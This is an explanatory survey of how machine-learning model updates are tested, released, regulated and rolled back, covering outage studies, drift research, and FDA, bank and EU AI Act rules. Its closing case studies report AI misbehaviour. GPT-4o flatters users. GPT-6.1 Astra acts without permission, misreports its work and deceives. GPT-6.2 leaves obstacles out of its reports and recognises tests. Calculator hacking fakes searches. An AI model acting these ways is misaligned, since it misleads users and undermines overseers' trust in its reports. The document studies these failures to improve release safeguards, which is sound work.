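*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous pipelines. It classifies each outage by whether machine learning caused it and, separately, by whether it came from the difficulty of coordinating many computers (a distributed-systems problem). Most outages were not specific to machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports that 30% were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. An outage could belong to both groups or neither.

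The usual causes on McGlohon's list are overloaded servers, unexpected interactions between systems, and rollouts that nobody had checked properly. The last is a failure of the release process and can happen even with a good model. Canary releases and rollback suit such faults well, because the faults usually show up at once and restoring the old version fixes them.

McGlohon describes another kind of outage, in which a fault stops new models from reaching the serving system. A champion-challenger gate then has no challenger to test. Users keep getting predictions from the old model, which slowly become less accurate, until the developer notices the problem on a dashboard or users lose trust. Rollback doesn't help because the old model is already in service. The pipeline needs alerts both for bad challengers and for a champion that has gone too long without being replaced.

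The 30% figure measures how often machine learning caused a recorded outage, which may be very different from its share of the harm. People can only investigate outages they notice, and a model that approves slightly more fraud each week may never count as one. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, says that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often the first to detect an incident. Uber's account, by contrast, describes problems surfacing within hours, but the two accounts cover different companies four years apart, and Uber's newer monitoring may explain some of the difference.

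The figure also depends on which incidents engineers count as machine-learning failures. Uber says many of its severe incidents begin with a change in upstream data, such as values that unexpectedly go missing. One engineer could count such an incident as a machine-learning failure because the model's predictions became wrong, while another could call it an ordinary data fault.

### Do models get worse with age?

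The most quoted figure on this subject is that 91% of models degrade over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who simulated releases on recorded data. They combined four types of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs, and found degradation in 91% of them. For each pair they ran 20,000 trials, in which they trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay. They measured ageing as:

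relative error = MSE(*t*₀ + *dT*) / MSE(*t*₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, *t*₀ is the time of training and *dT* is the model's age. A value of 2 means the MSE has doubled since training.

NannyML, which sells monitoring software, put the figure in the headline of *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023). None of the models was in production, and the paper gives no threshold for how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. Of the 32 datasets, 15 are flight delays at different American airports and 11 are share prices, so one bad year for air travel or the stock market could affect many of them.

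A more serious weakness is that the measure compares a model with its own past. If the world has become harder to predict, retraining would not bring the error back down. Suppose a model predicts a share price with a typical error of 2%, and the price rises from $100 to $200. The typical error doubles from $2 to $4, so the squared error rises from 4 to 16 and the relative error is 4. The model looks four times worse, although its percentage error has not changed.

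Vela and colleagues have better evidence for their claim that models age differently on the same data. On one weather dataset, a neural network performed well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Both models were tested on the same weather, so weather that became harder to predict can't explain the difference. A company should therefore choose a retraining schedule for each model. If it expects to keep a challenger for a long time, it should test that model on data from well after the training period.

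To find out what retraining would gain, a company has to compare the old model with a new one on the same cases. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for clinical models. It defines ageing as the old model's loss of AUC, as a share of how far the new model is above guessing:

ageing = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

If a model trained this year scores 0.80 and one trained three years ago scores 0.77, the ageing effect is 0.03/0.30, or 10%. A drop that affects both models equally leaves the numerator unchanged. *Drift Happens* (2026) instead averages accuracy over all models of the same age, whichever period they were trained on. This reduces the influence of any one difficult period, but only the earliest models have test data far enough ahead to be scored at the greatest ages, so the two ends of the curve describe different sets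 of models.

*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) shows why malware detectors need retraining. Detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malicious programs in some test weeks in October. Detectors trained in September caught more than 95% of the same programs, so the older detectors were at least 20 percentage points worse after about two months. The decline was not steady. On one dataset, even old detectors caught over 80% in the last week of November, perhaps because older kinds of malware had returned.

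Where retraining is worthwhile, a drift detector may not reduce it by much. *McUDI* (2024) tested models that predict failures in computer systems, with 25 opportunities to retrain. Results were best when the models were retrained every time and worst when they were never retrained. On disk failures, the paper's own detector did about as well as retraining every time, with an AUC of around 91%, but it triggered an average of 23.5 retrainings out of 25. A company using it would avoid only 6% of retrainings and would have to maintain the detector.

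### Better on stored data, but not with customers

A held-out test is a useful release gate only if a challenger that does better on the test also does better in service. Bernardi and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com reported in 2019 that a model's gains on stored data were a poor guide to its gains with real customers. One possible reason is that the two tests measure different things. For example, a travel site may train a model to predict which hotels people will click on, but it earns money when they book and stay. A model can also become more accurate in cases where the customer would have made the same choice anyway.

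Later industry accounts also describe a gap between offline and production performance, but they add no measurements. Uber gives this gap as a reason for its staged releases, since a model that does well offline may fail in production because of drift or a fault in how it connects to other systems. In the Hearthstone program described in the previous section, large gains in simulation did not clearly carry over to live games. By contrast, Manapat reports that at Stripe, the retrained fraud model that did much worse on validation data was also worse in production.

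These results are consistent if offline tests identify bad challengers well but rank good ones poorly. Companies seldom run live tests on challengers that failed offline, so the published comparisons mostly cover models that had already passed, which makes offline and live gains look less related than they are. For example, if the gains are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 across all challengers, and a company runs live tests only on the fifth with the best offline results, the correlation within that fifth is about 0.26. With 25 live tests, the 95% interval around that figure would run from roughly −0.15 to 0.59, so the company could easily conclude that offline and live gains are unrelated. Random variation in the live results would weaken the correlation further.

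To measure the true relation between offline and live results, a company would have to run small live tests on some challengers that failed offline. That would be unwise for a model that might harm people, but a shop could do it with recommendations. Without such tests, a low correlation among finalists is a reason to choose between them with a live test, but not to drop the offline gate.

### What engineers say they do

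Pipeline records omit much of the work that keeps a model in service. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who work on applications such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. They concluded that success depends on how fast a team can try ideas, how early it finds errors, and how well it tracks versions.

To keep a model accurate, the engineers usually trained a new one on fresh data. To keep releases reliable, they took turns being on call, returned to earlier models, and wrote rules to block obviously wrong outputs. These rules can become elaborate, and they protect customers even when no one knows why the model failed. For instance, a shop could refuse to show any predicted delivery time below five minutes. The rule would keep working after a rollback, which is useful if the old model has the same fault.

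*Operationalizing Machine Learning* describes teams that relied on undocumented "tribal knowledge" about their pipelines because changing something quickly in response to a bug left little time to write the change down. Missing records can make rollback fail. If someone fixed a feature by hand while version 7 of a model was in service and told only a colleague, restoring the version 7 file from the registry won't restore the system that worked.

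A later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), focuses on the strategies engineers use to sustain a model's performance. Some of these, such as being on call, need people. This is compatible with Google's records of pipelines that train several models a day, because software can run the training while people decide what an alert means, whether a drop in accuracy matters and which version to restore. Records of training runs and releases would not include those decisions.

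The main themes had emerged by the 16th interview and the remaining interviews confirmed them, which suggests that interviewing more engineers like these would have added little. The interviews don't show how common each practice is. If 12 of the 18 engineers had mentioned a practice, the 95% interval for its true frequency would be about 41% to 87%, even if they had been chosen at random. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) is more recent but smaller, based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. Their median experience was four years. The study covers how engineers turn a prototype into a product, an earlier stage than replacing a champion.

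### Who is missing from the evidence

Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers responsible for models in continuing use, and Google's records cover pipelines that had released a model. Both samples leave out teams that abandoned a model after a bad release and companies that put a model into service once and never checked it again. The second group may be large and might benefit most from a drift monitor, but it has no pipeline records to analyse and no machine-learning engineer to interview.

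Companies that publish accounts of their safeguards also choose what to include. Engineering blogs help to recruit staff, so a release that cost customers money is an awkward subject. Postmortems are more candid because they are meant to prevent a repeat, but most stay inside the company. Even the Google outages all come from one pipeline that reliability specialists had looked after for years, so they may include fewer of the simple mistakes a new team would make.

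The available figures on how many teams use safeguards probably overstate normal practice because they come from Google and Uber, whose central platforms supply these tools ready-made. About half of Google's pipelines had standard validation steps, and over three-quarters of Uber's critical online uses had shadow tests. Uber also assigned engineers to help teams set up the tools. A small lender would have to buy or build each part itself, and with 200 applications a day it would wait much longer than Uber to learn whether a challenger was any good.

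## What regulators require of models that change after approval

Uber and Google chose their own release safeguards, but a company that sells diagnostic software or runs a large bank also has to satisfy a regulator. A model that is retrained every month is awkward to regulate because reviewing every new version is slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both allow the regulator to review the process that produces new versions instead. Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain mostly leave the process to the bank and publish guidance on how to control it.

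### Medical devices: approving updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes a medical device on the US market normally has to apply to the FDA again. In December 2022, Congress added an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, later release the updates it covers without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August.

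Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the three parts of such a plan. The table applies them to an invented program that flags bleeding on brain scans.

| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether software or a person will carry it out | Retraining every quarter on scans from more hospitals, and support for a second brand of scanner |
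| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release updates | On 2,000 unseen scans, a new version must catch more bleeds and lose no more than two points of specificity |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Training on the second scanner's images might cause more false alarms on the first |

Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so this plan could not turn the program into a brain tumour detector. Plans are voluntary, and the FDA only recommends what to put in one. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker must follow it. If the maker releases an update without running a test in the protocol, the plan doesn't cover that update. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new application.

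The FDA recommends holding test data out of training and tuning, but it sets no limit on how many updates a maker can test on the same data. A maker could write its own limit into the protocol. One of Feng and colleagues' methods for reusing test data works best when the maker has committed to an updating plan.

For the impact assessment, the FDA recommends comparing the device after each change with the device before any changes. This guards against bio-creep, but in Feng and colleagues' simulations, a gate that tested only against the first model allowed later gains to be lost. Congress set a similar baseline in section 515C for companies that seek clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on sale. They must compare it with the older device's original version, so that one maker's gradual losses don't become another maker's starting point.

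The protocol can include monitoring after release and a procedure for returning to the previous version, but no part of the plan is devoted to rollback. With or without a plan, every maker must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused. It must also tell the FDA within ten working days if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. Withdrawing an update that had started to miss bleeds would probably count as a correction or removal, so the maker would have to report the rollback to the FDA, whereas an online shop could keep one private.

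A plan can provide for automatic updates, so nobody has to approve each version. It can also allow each hospital to have its own version, but such updates are hard to test. A hospital with 500 test scans, 50 of which show bleeding, can measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about eight percentage points, so it could not reliably detect a loss of five.

One early predetermined change control plan, for Caption Guidance, came before the law. The FDA authorised this software in February 2020 to help medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart, and highlighted the maker's use of the plan in its 2021 action plan for AI devices. The number of plans authorised since then would not show how well they work, because a maker that stays within its plan documents each update in its own quality records. The public doesn't see how many updates failed their tests or did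 worse in hospitals.

### American banks: guidance without enforcement

For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. It included a champion-challenger test called "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank that had adjusted a model compared the forecasts of the old and new versions with actual outcomes. If the new version did no better, the bank was to expect more work before replacing the old one.

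The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, omits parallel outcomes analysis and does not mention challenger models or rollback. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, both in validation and in later monitoring. It also suggests benchmarking against other models when a model's theory is hard to assess. If a model deteriorates, the listed responses are to adjust it, redevelop it, or add an overlay (a correction to its output).

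Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete. Reviewers should be independent enough to stay objective, but the agencies consider the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation.

None of this is mandatory, and the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. Although the 2011 document was called guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions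 unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can act with little supervision. The *American Banker* piece agrees that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. Examiners would still ask a bank how it tests and monitors these systems, and the bank would have no agreed standard to meet.

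The OCC partly answered this objection on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new name for AI, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes what examiners may consider, including human approval for consequential decisions and procedures to suspend a system or reverse its harmful actions. Reversing actions goes further than rollback, which only restores the old model.

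According to Steptoe, the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates or a supplier's changes alter its behaviour. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative levels of risk, none with fixed controls. It lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses examiners may watch more closely.

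Examiners had been raising these subjects for months. In June they asked banks about "kill switches", according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they also wanted to know whether people remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

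FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' powers, because she believes the changes leave banks more vulnerable to cyberattacks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency behind SR 26-2, has asked banks how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from controlled experiments. A canary release with a fixed limit on losses would be a good example of a controlled experiment.

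### British banks: when small changes add up

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, deals directly with models that recalibrate themselves. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 sets expectations, which are weaker than legal rules but stronger than the American guidance. The PRA expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible and to assess itself against the principles every year.

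The PRA expects banks to compare a model's output with that of challenger models where practicable. It uses "challenger" more broadly than engineers do, to mean any alternative model that helps to check the first, including a retired one. For material changes, the PRA also expects parallel outcomes analysis, the test that the American agencies dropped. Material changes include those that build up in a model that adapts by itself.

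During the consultation, some respondents objected that automatically recalculating test results would take a lot of computing power and might be impractical for trading and pricing models. The Prudential Regulation Authority replied in *PS6/23* (2023) that many small recalibrations could add up to a material change that nobody had tested. It kept the expectation but merged it with the one for model changes in general.

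Suppose each weekly recalibration raises a model's loss estimates by 0.2%, and the bank considers a change of 5% material. No single week comes close to that limit, but the total passes it after 25 weeks. To catch this, the bank has to compare each version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with the previous week's.

The PRA expects a bank to define in advance which changes are material and which committee or person approves them. The PRA's definition of a model includes statistical methods with qualitative outputs, so a gate that turns test results into "promote" or "reject" might itself count as a model and need validation.

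Validators should report to different managers from the developers and have no stake in whether a model is approved. This makes the validators independent but doesn't guarantee that their test data is. The bank is supposed to act on the validators' findings, so the developers learn what failed. If the validators then test the corrected model on the same cases, those cases are not an audit set.

### The European Union: changes fixed in advance

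The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, but as of late 2026 companies do not yet have to comply with them. An amending law postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

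The provider of a high-risk system must assess whether the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements before putting it into use, and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the provider fixed the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

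This resembles an FDA plan, except that for credit scoring the provider does the assessment itself. A bank that builds its own model could therefore write the plan, approve it and follow it without prior outside review.

Article 15 requires developers of a system that keeps learning to remove the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The bank in the earlier example has this problem because it has no repayment records for applicants its champion rejected. The Act does not prescribe a remedy, so the bank would have to decide whether to approve a random sample of those applicants.

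The EU AI Act requires test data for an independent evaluation before release. After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the provider finds that the system no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system under Article 20. Rollback may be the quickest correction if the old version complied.

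Most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If regulators treat retraining as such a change, a bank could have a reason to keep an ageing champion. Companies including Airbus and ASML asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in applying the Act, while civil-society groups campaigned against delay.

### Whether a person has to approve the new model

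None of the four regimes requires a person to approve every new version.

| Part of the pipeline | US medical devices | US banks | UK banks | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test data | Recommended, and binding once in an authorised plan | Suggested | Performance tests expected, but no held-out set by name | Mandatory from 2027 or 2028 |
| Comparison with the old model | Recommended | Absent since April 2026 | Expected for material changes | Absent |
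| Monitoring after release | Reports of serious harm mandatory, the rest set by the plan | Recommended | Expected | Mandatory from 2027 or 2028 |
| Canary release | Not required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Rollback | Optional part of a plan | Absent | Not named, but banks should have ways to restrict a model | One way to make a mandatory correction |
| Replacement without a human decision | Allowed if the plan provides for it | Not ruled out | Possible for changes that are not material | Allowed for changes fixed in advance |

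For medical devices and EU high-risk systems, people can decide once, when they approve the plan, and software can then apply that decision to each version. The AI Act also requires human oversight of a system in use, which means someone must be able to override its outputs or stop it, but it doesn't require a person to choose between the champion and the challenger. The British approach involves a person only when a change is large enough, so how often that happens depends on where the bank sets the limit.

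If a company retrained 400 models a week and each approval took half an hour, approving every version would take 200 hours a week, which is full-time work for five people. A reviewer who saw only the gate's results would have no better information than the software. Human approval adds more when the reviewer knows something the gate doesn't measure, such as the result of a telephone survey of cardholders.

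Almost none of these rules would apply to the hypothetical payment processor. It is neither a bank nor a device maker, and the AI Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes fraud detection. The guidance would affect it indirectly if a large bank bought its service, because American and British supervisors want banks to validate and monitor the models they buy.

There is little evidence on whether any of these regimes prevents bad releases, partly because regulators don't collect the data needed to tell. British banks give the PRA their self-assessments only on request. The PRA planned to examine a sample of firms in the first year, which could show whether they follow the principles but not whether doing so reduces losses. American supervisors do not criticise banks for ignoring SR 26-2, so their criticisms can't be used to measure compliance. To judge the effect, a regulator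 would need to know how many updates each company released, rejected and withdrew, and how the released ones performed. The FDA could collect this most easily, because every authorised plan already specifies the tests that an update must pass.

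## Model releases that were withdrawn or held back

Regulators don't count failed updates, so the public usually learns of one when customers complain and the company explains what happened. The fullest explanation so far concerns an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

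### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each update, OpenAI's staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one candidate and evaluate it. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward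 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the over-optimised reward models described earlier, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the cause, such as training the same update without the thumbs ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

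| Stage | What happened | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good results, but no release test for sycophancy | No |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for harm by malicious users | No |
| Hands-on testing | Some experts felt the behaviour was slightly off | It gave a warning, which OpenAI overruled |
| A/B test | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it | No, it became the main argument for launch |
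| Gradual release | Everyone had the update by the second day | Too short to help |
| Monitoring | Showed the problem by Sunday | Yes |
| New system prompt, then rollback | Restored the old version by about Tuesday | Yes, for later conversations |

### Why more of the same tests would not have helped

The A/B test used new conversations and measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the measure was not independent of the training, and a favourable result was likely whether the answers had become more useful or only more pleasant.

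If 52% of 10,000 users preferred the new version, the result would be four standard errors above an even split. With a million users it would be 40, and the case for launch would look overwhelming. Neither more users nor more maths and coding questions in the offline tests would have helped. An audit set would not have helped either, because nobody had tuned the model to particular test questions.

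A small test for bias towards the user would have been more useful. For example, testers could show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its verdicts. If they used 400 plans and the verdict changed on a quarter of them, the difference between the two sets of verdicts would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a ten-point bias would be easy to see. OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

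Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers, and OpenAI also calls the decision wrong. How bad the decision looked at the time depends on how often testers feel uneasy about good updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Then only 23% of the updates they object to are bad, and a veto would block more than three good updates for each bad one. A better rule would be to delay the launch until someone has written a test for whatever is bothering the testers, which would hold up a good update for days or weeks instead of blocking it.

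OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with deception or personality block a launch even when A/B results were good, and to sometimes let volunteers try an early version. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

### Anthropic's three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that occurred a few months later in the systems that run Claude, the company's family of language models. Rolling back the models would not have fixed these faults, because the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, had not changed.

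| Fault | Start | Effect | Known reach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September and reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Rollback on 2 September |
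| A change to how Claude picks words exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from the options | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks, including Haiku on 4 September and Opus on 12 September |

Anthropic had most of the usual safeguards. Its engineers ran benchmarks and safety tests, tried changes by hand, and released them to small canary groups first. But it was users who raised the alarm. Their complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation, so Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. On 29 August a change to how it spread traffic across servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped, but the engineers didn't immediately connect them with such a routine change.

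The problem was hard to detect partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmarks barely moved. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Even without these obstacles, an average over all requests would have been a poor way to detect the problem. Suppose Claude answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about 550,000 questions before the change and as many after it. If 16% do, accuracy falls by 3.2 points and about 1,600 questions before and after are enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 60 questions on each, because the difference between them is the full 20 points.

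All these tests have to reach the servers by the same route as customers' requests, because a benchmark sent straight to a healthy server would never show the routing fault. Anthropic therefore planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, along with more sensitive tests that can tell a working setup from a broken one.

The misrouting also affected some users more than the average suggests. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages probably went there too, so some people got poor responses throughout a conversation. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

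The compiler bug is a good argument for rolling back before anyone understands the cause. In December 2024 engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely word. The following August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem. This exposed a different bug, which came and went depending on what the computer had just been doing and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there anyway.

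Overlapping faults can also make a successful rollback look like a failure. If a team withdraws one faulty change while two other faults continue, average quality may hardly improve, and the team may conclude that it blamed the wrong change. A gate that treats only new weights as a challenger would have missed all three faults. The gate needs to test the combination of model, settings and servers that customers will use.

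### A sepsis alert that no older version could replace

A 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues describes a case where the patients changed. The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model from the medical-records company Epic to warn staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the model began raising spurious alerts, and the hospital's clinical AI committee, whose chair co-wrote the letter, switched it off.

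The pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. Suppose 200 feverish patients a week include 40 with sepsis, and the model raises an alert for all 200. One alert in five is right. If another 200 patients arrive with fevers caused by Covid and the model raises alerts for them too, only one alert in ten is right, and staff have twice as many to check.

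Restoring an earlier version would not have helped, because it would have learned the same relation from patients before the pandemic. Retraining would have needed outcomes from enough new patients. The hospital went back to relying on its staff's judgement, much as a pipeline can hand doubtful cases to people. Switching off the alert also removed the correct warnings, so the decision made sense only if staff could find the patients it would have correctly flagged in other ways. A hospital should plan for that before it depends on a model. Staff could not recover the time they had spent checking false alarms, and some may have learned to ignore alerts.

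### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision, in October 2026. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Both reports draw on the same Wall Street Journal article, and neither gives the test scores or the threshold for release.

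The new model had improved in that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and caution, since an agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Without a separate limit for each measure, the gain in persistence could have hidden the loss of control.

No customer had to return to an older model, because GPT-6 Astra was still the champion. OpenAI missed a launch date and had to do some further work, a small disruption compared with the GPT-4o case. The decision fits OpenAI's promise in 2025 to let bad behaviour block a release. Nobody will find out how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with millions of users, so OpenAI can't confirm that the gate was right, just as a lender can't confirm that a rejected applicant would have defaulted.

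Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The safety report published with it, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

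That is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have accepted a small loss in return for other gains. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published a margin for each measure before testing began.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes a good score less reassuring. If the failed tests guided the extra training, OpenAI needed different tests to judge the result, because the failed ones had become part of the training process.

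Sound tests may rank models differently on safety. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled challenging requests more safely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. Both findings can be true because refusing a harmful request and staying within an assigned task are different abilities.

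### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Ordinary conversations contain few clues that a model is being tested, and they cover subjects that no tester thought of. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses them to predict a candidate's behaviour:

1. Software takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
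2. The candidate writes the next answer in place of the old model's.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, counts each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader measures real conversations, which shows how good the forecast was.

This is close to a shadow test on stored inputs, and it likewise can't show how users would react.

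The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed each rate would be the same as for the previous model.

| Comparison | Replay | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the direction of changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 right | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 right |
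| Closer estimate for GPT-5.4, banned content | 6 of 9 categories | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer estimate for GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 categories | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer estimate for GPT-5.4, changes of at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 categories | No change: 3 of 11 |

Replay's lead of 12 to 7 is encouraging but uncertain. Even in the best case, where the two methods disagreed on only five changes and replay was right on all of them, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about 6% of the time.

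Overall, replay predicted rates of misbehavior no better than assuming that nothing would change, partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many categories. Replay did better on large changes, which are mainly what a release gate exists to catch. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, which is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects one answer in 100,000 from one that affects one in 1,000, but not to enforce a margin of 10%.

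The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. With a perfect copy of the live system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The audit would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but they established this only after the release, and calculator hacking was a fairly common fault.

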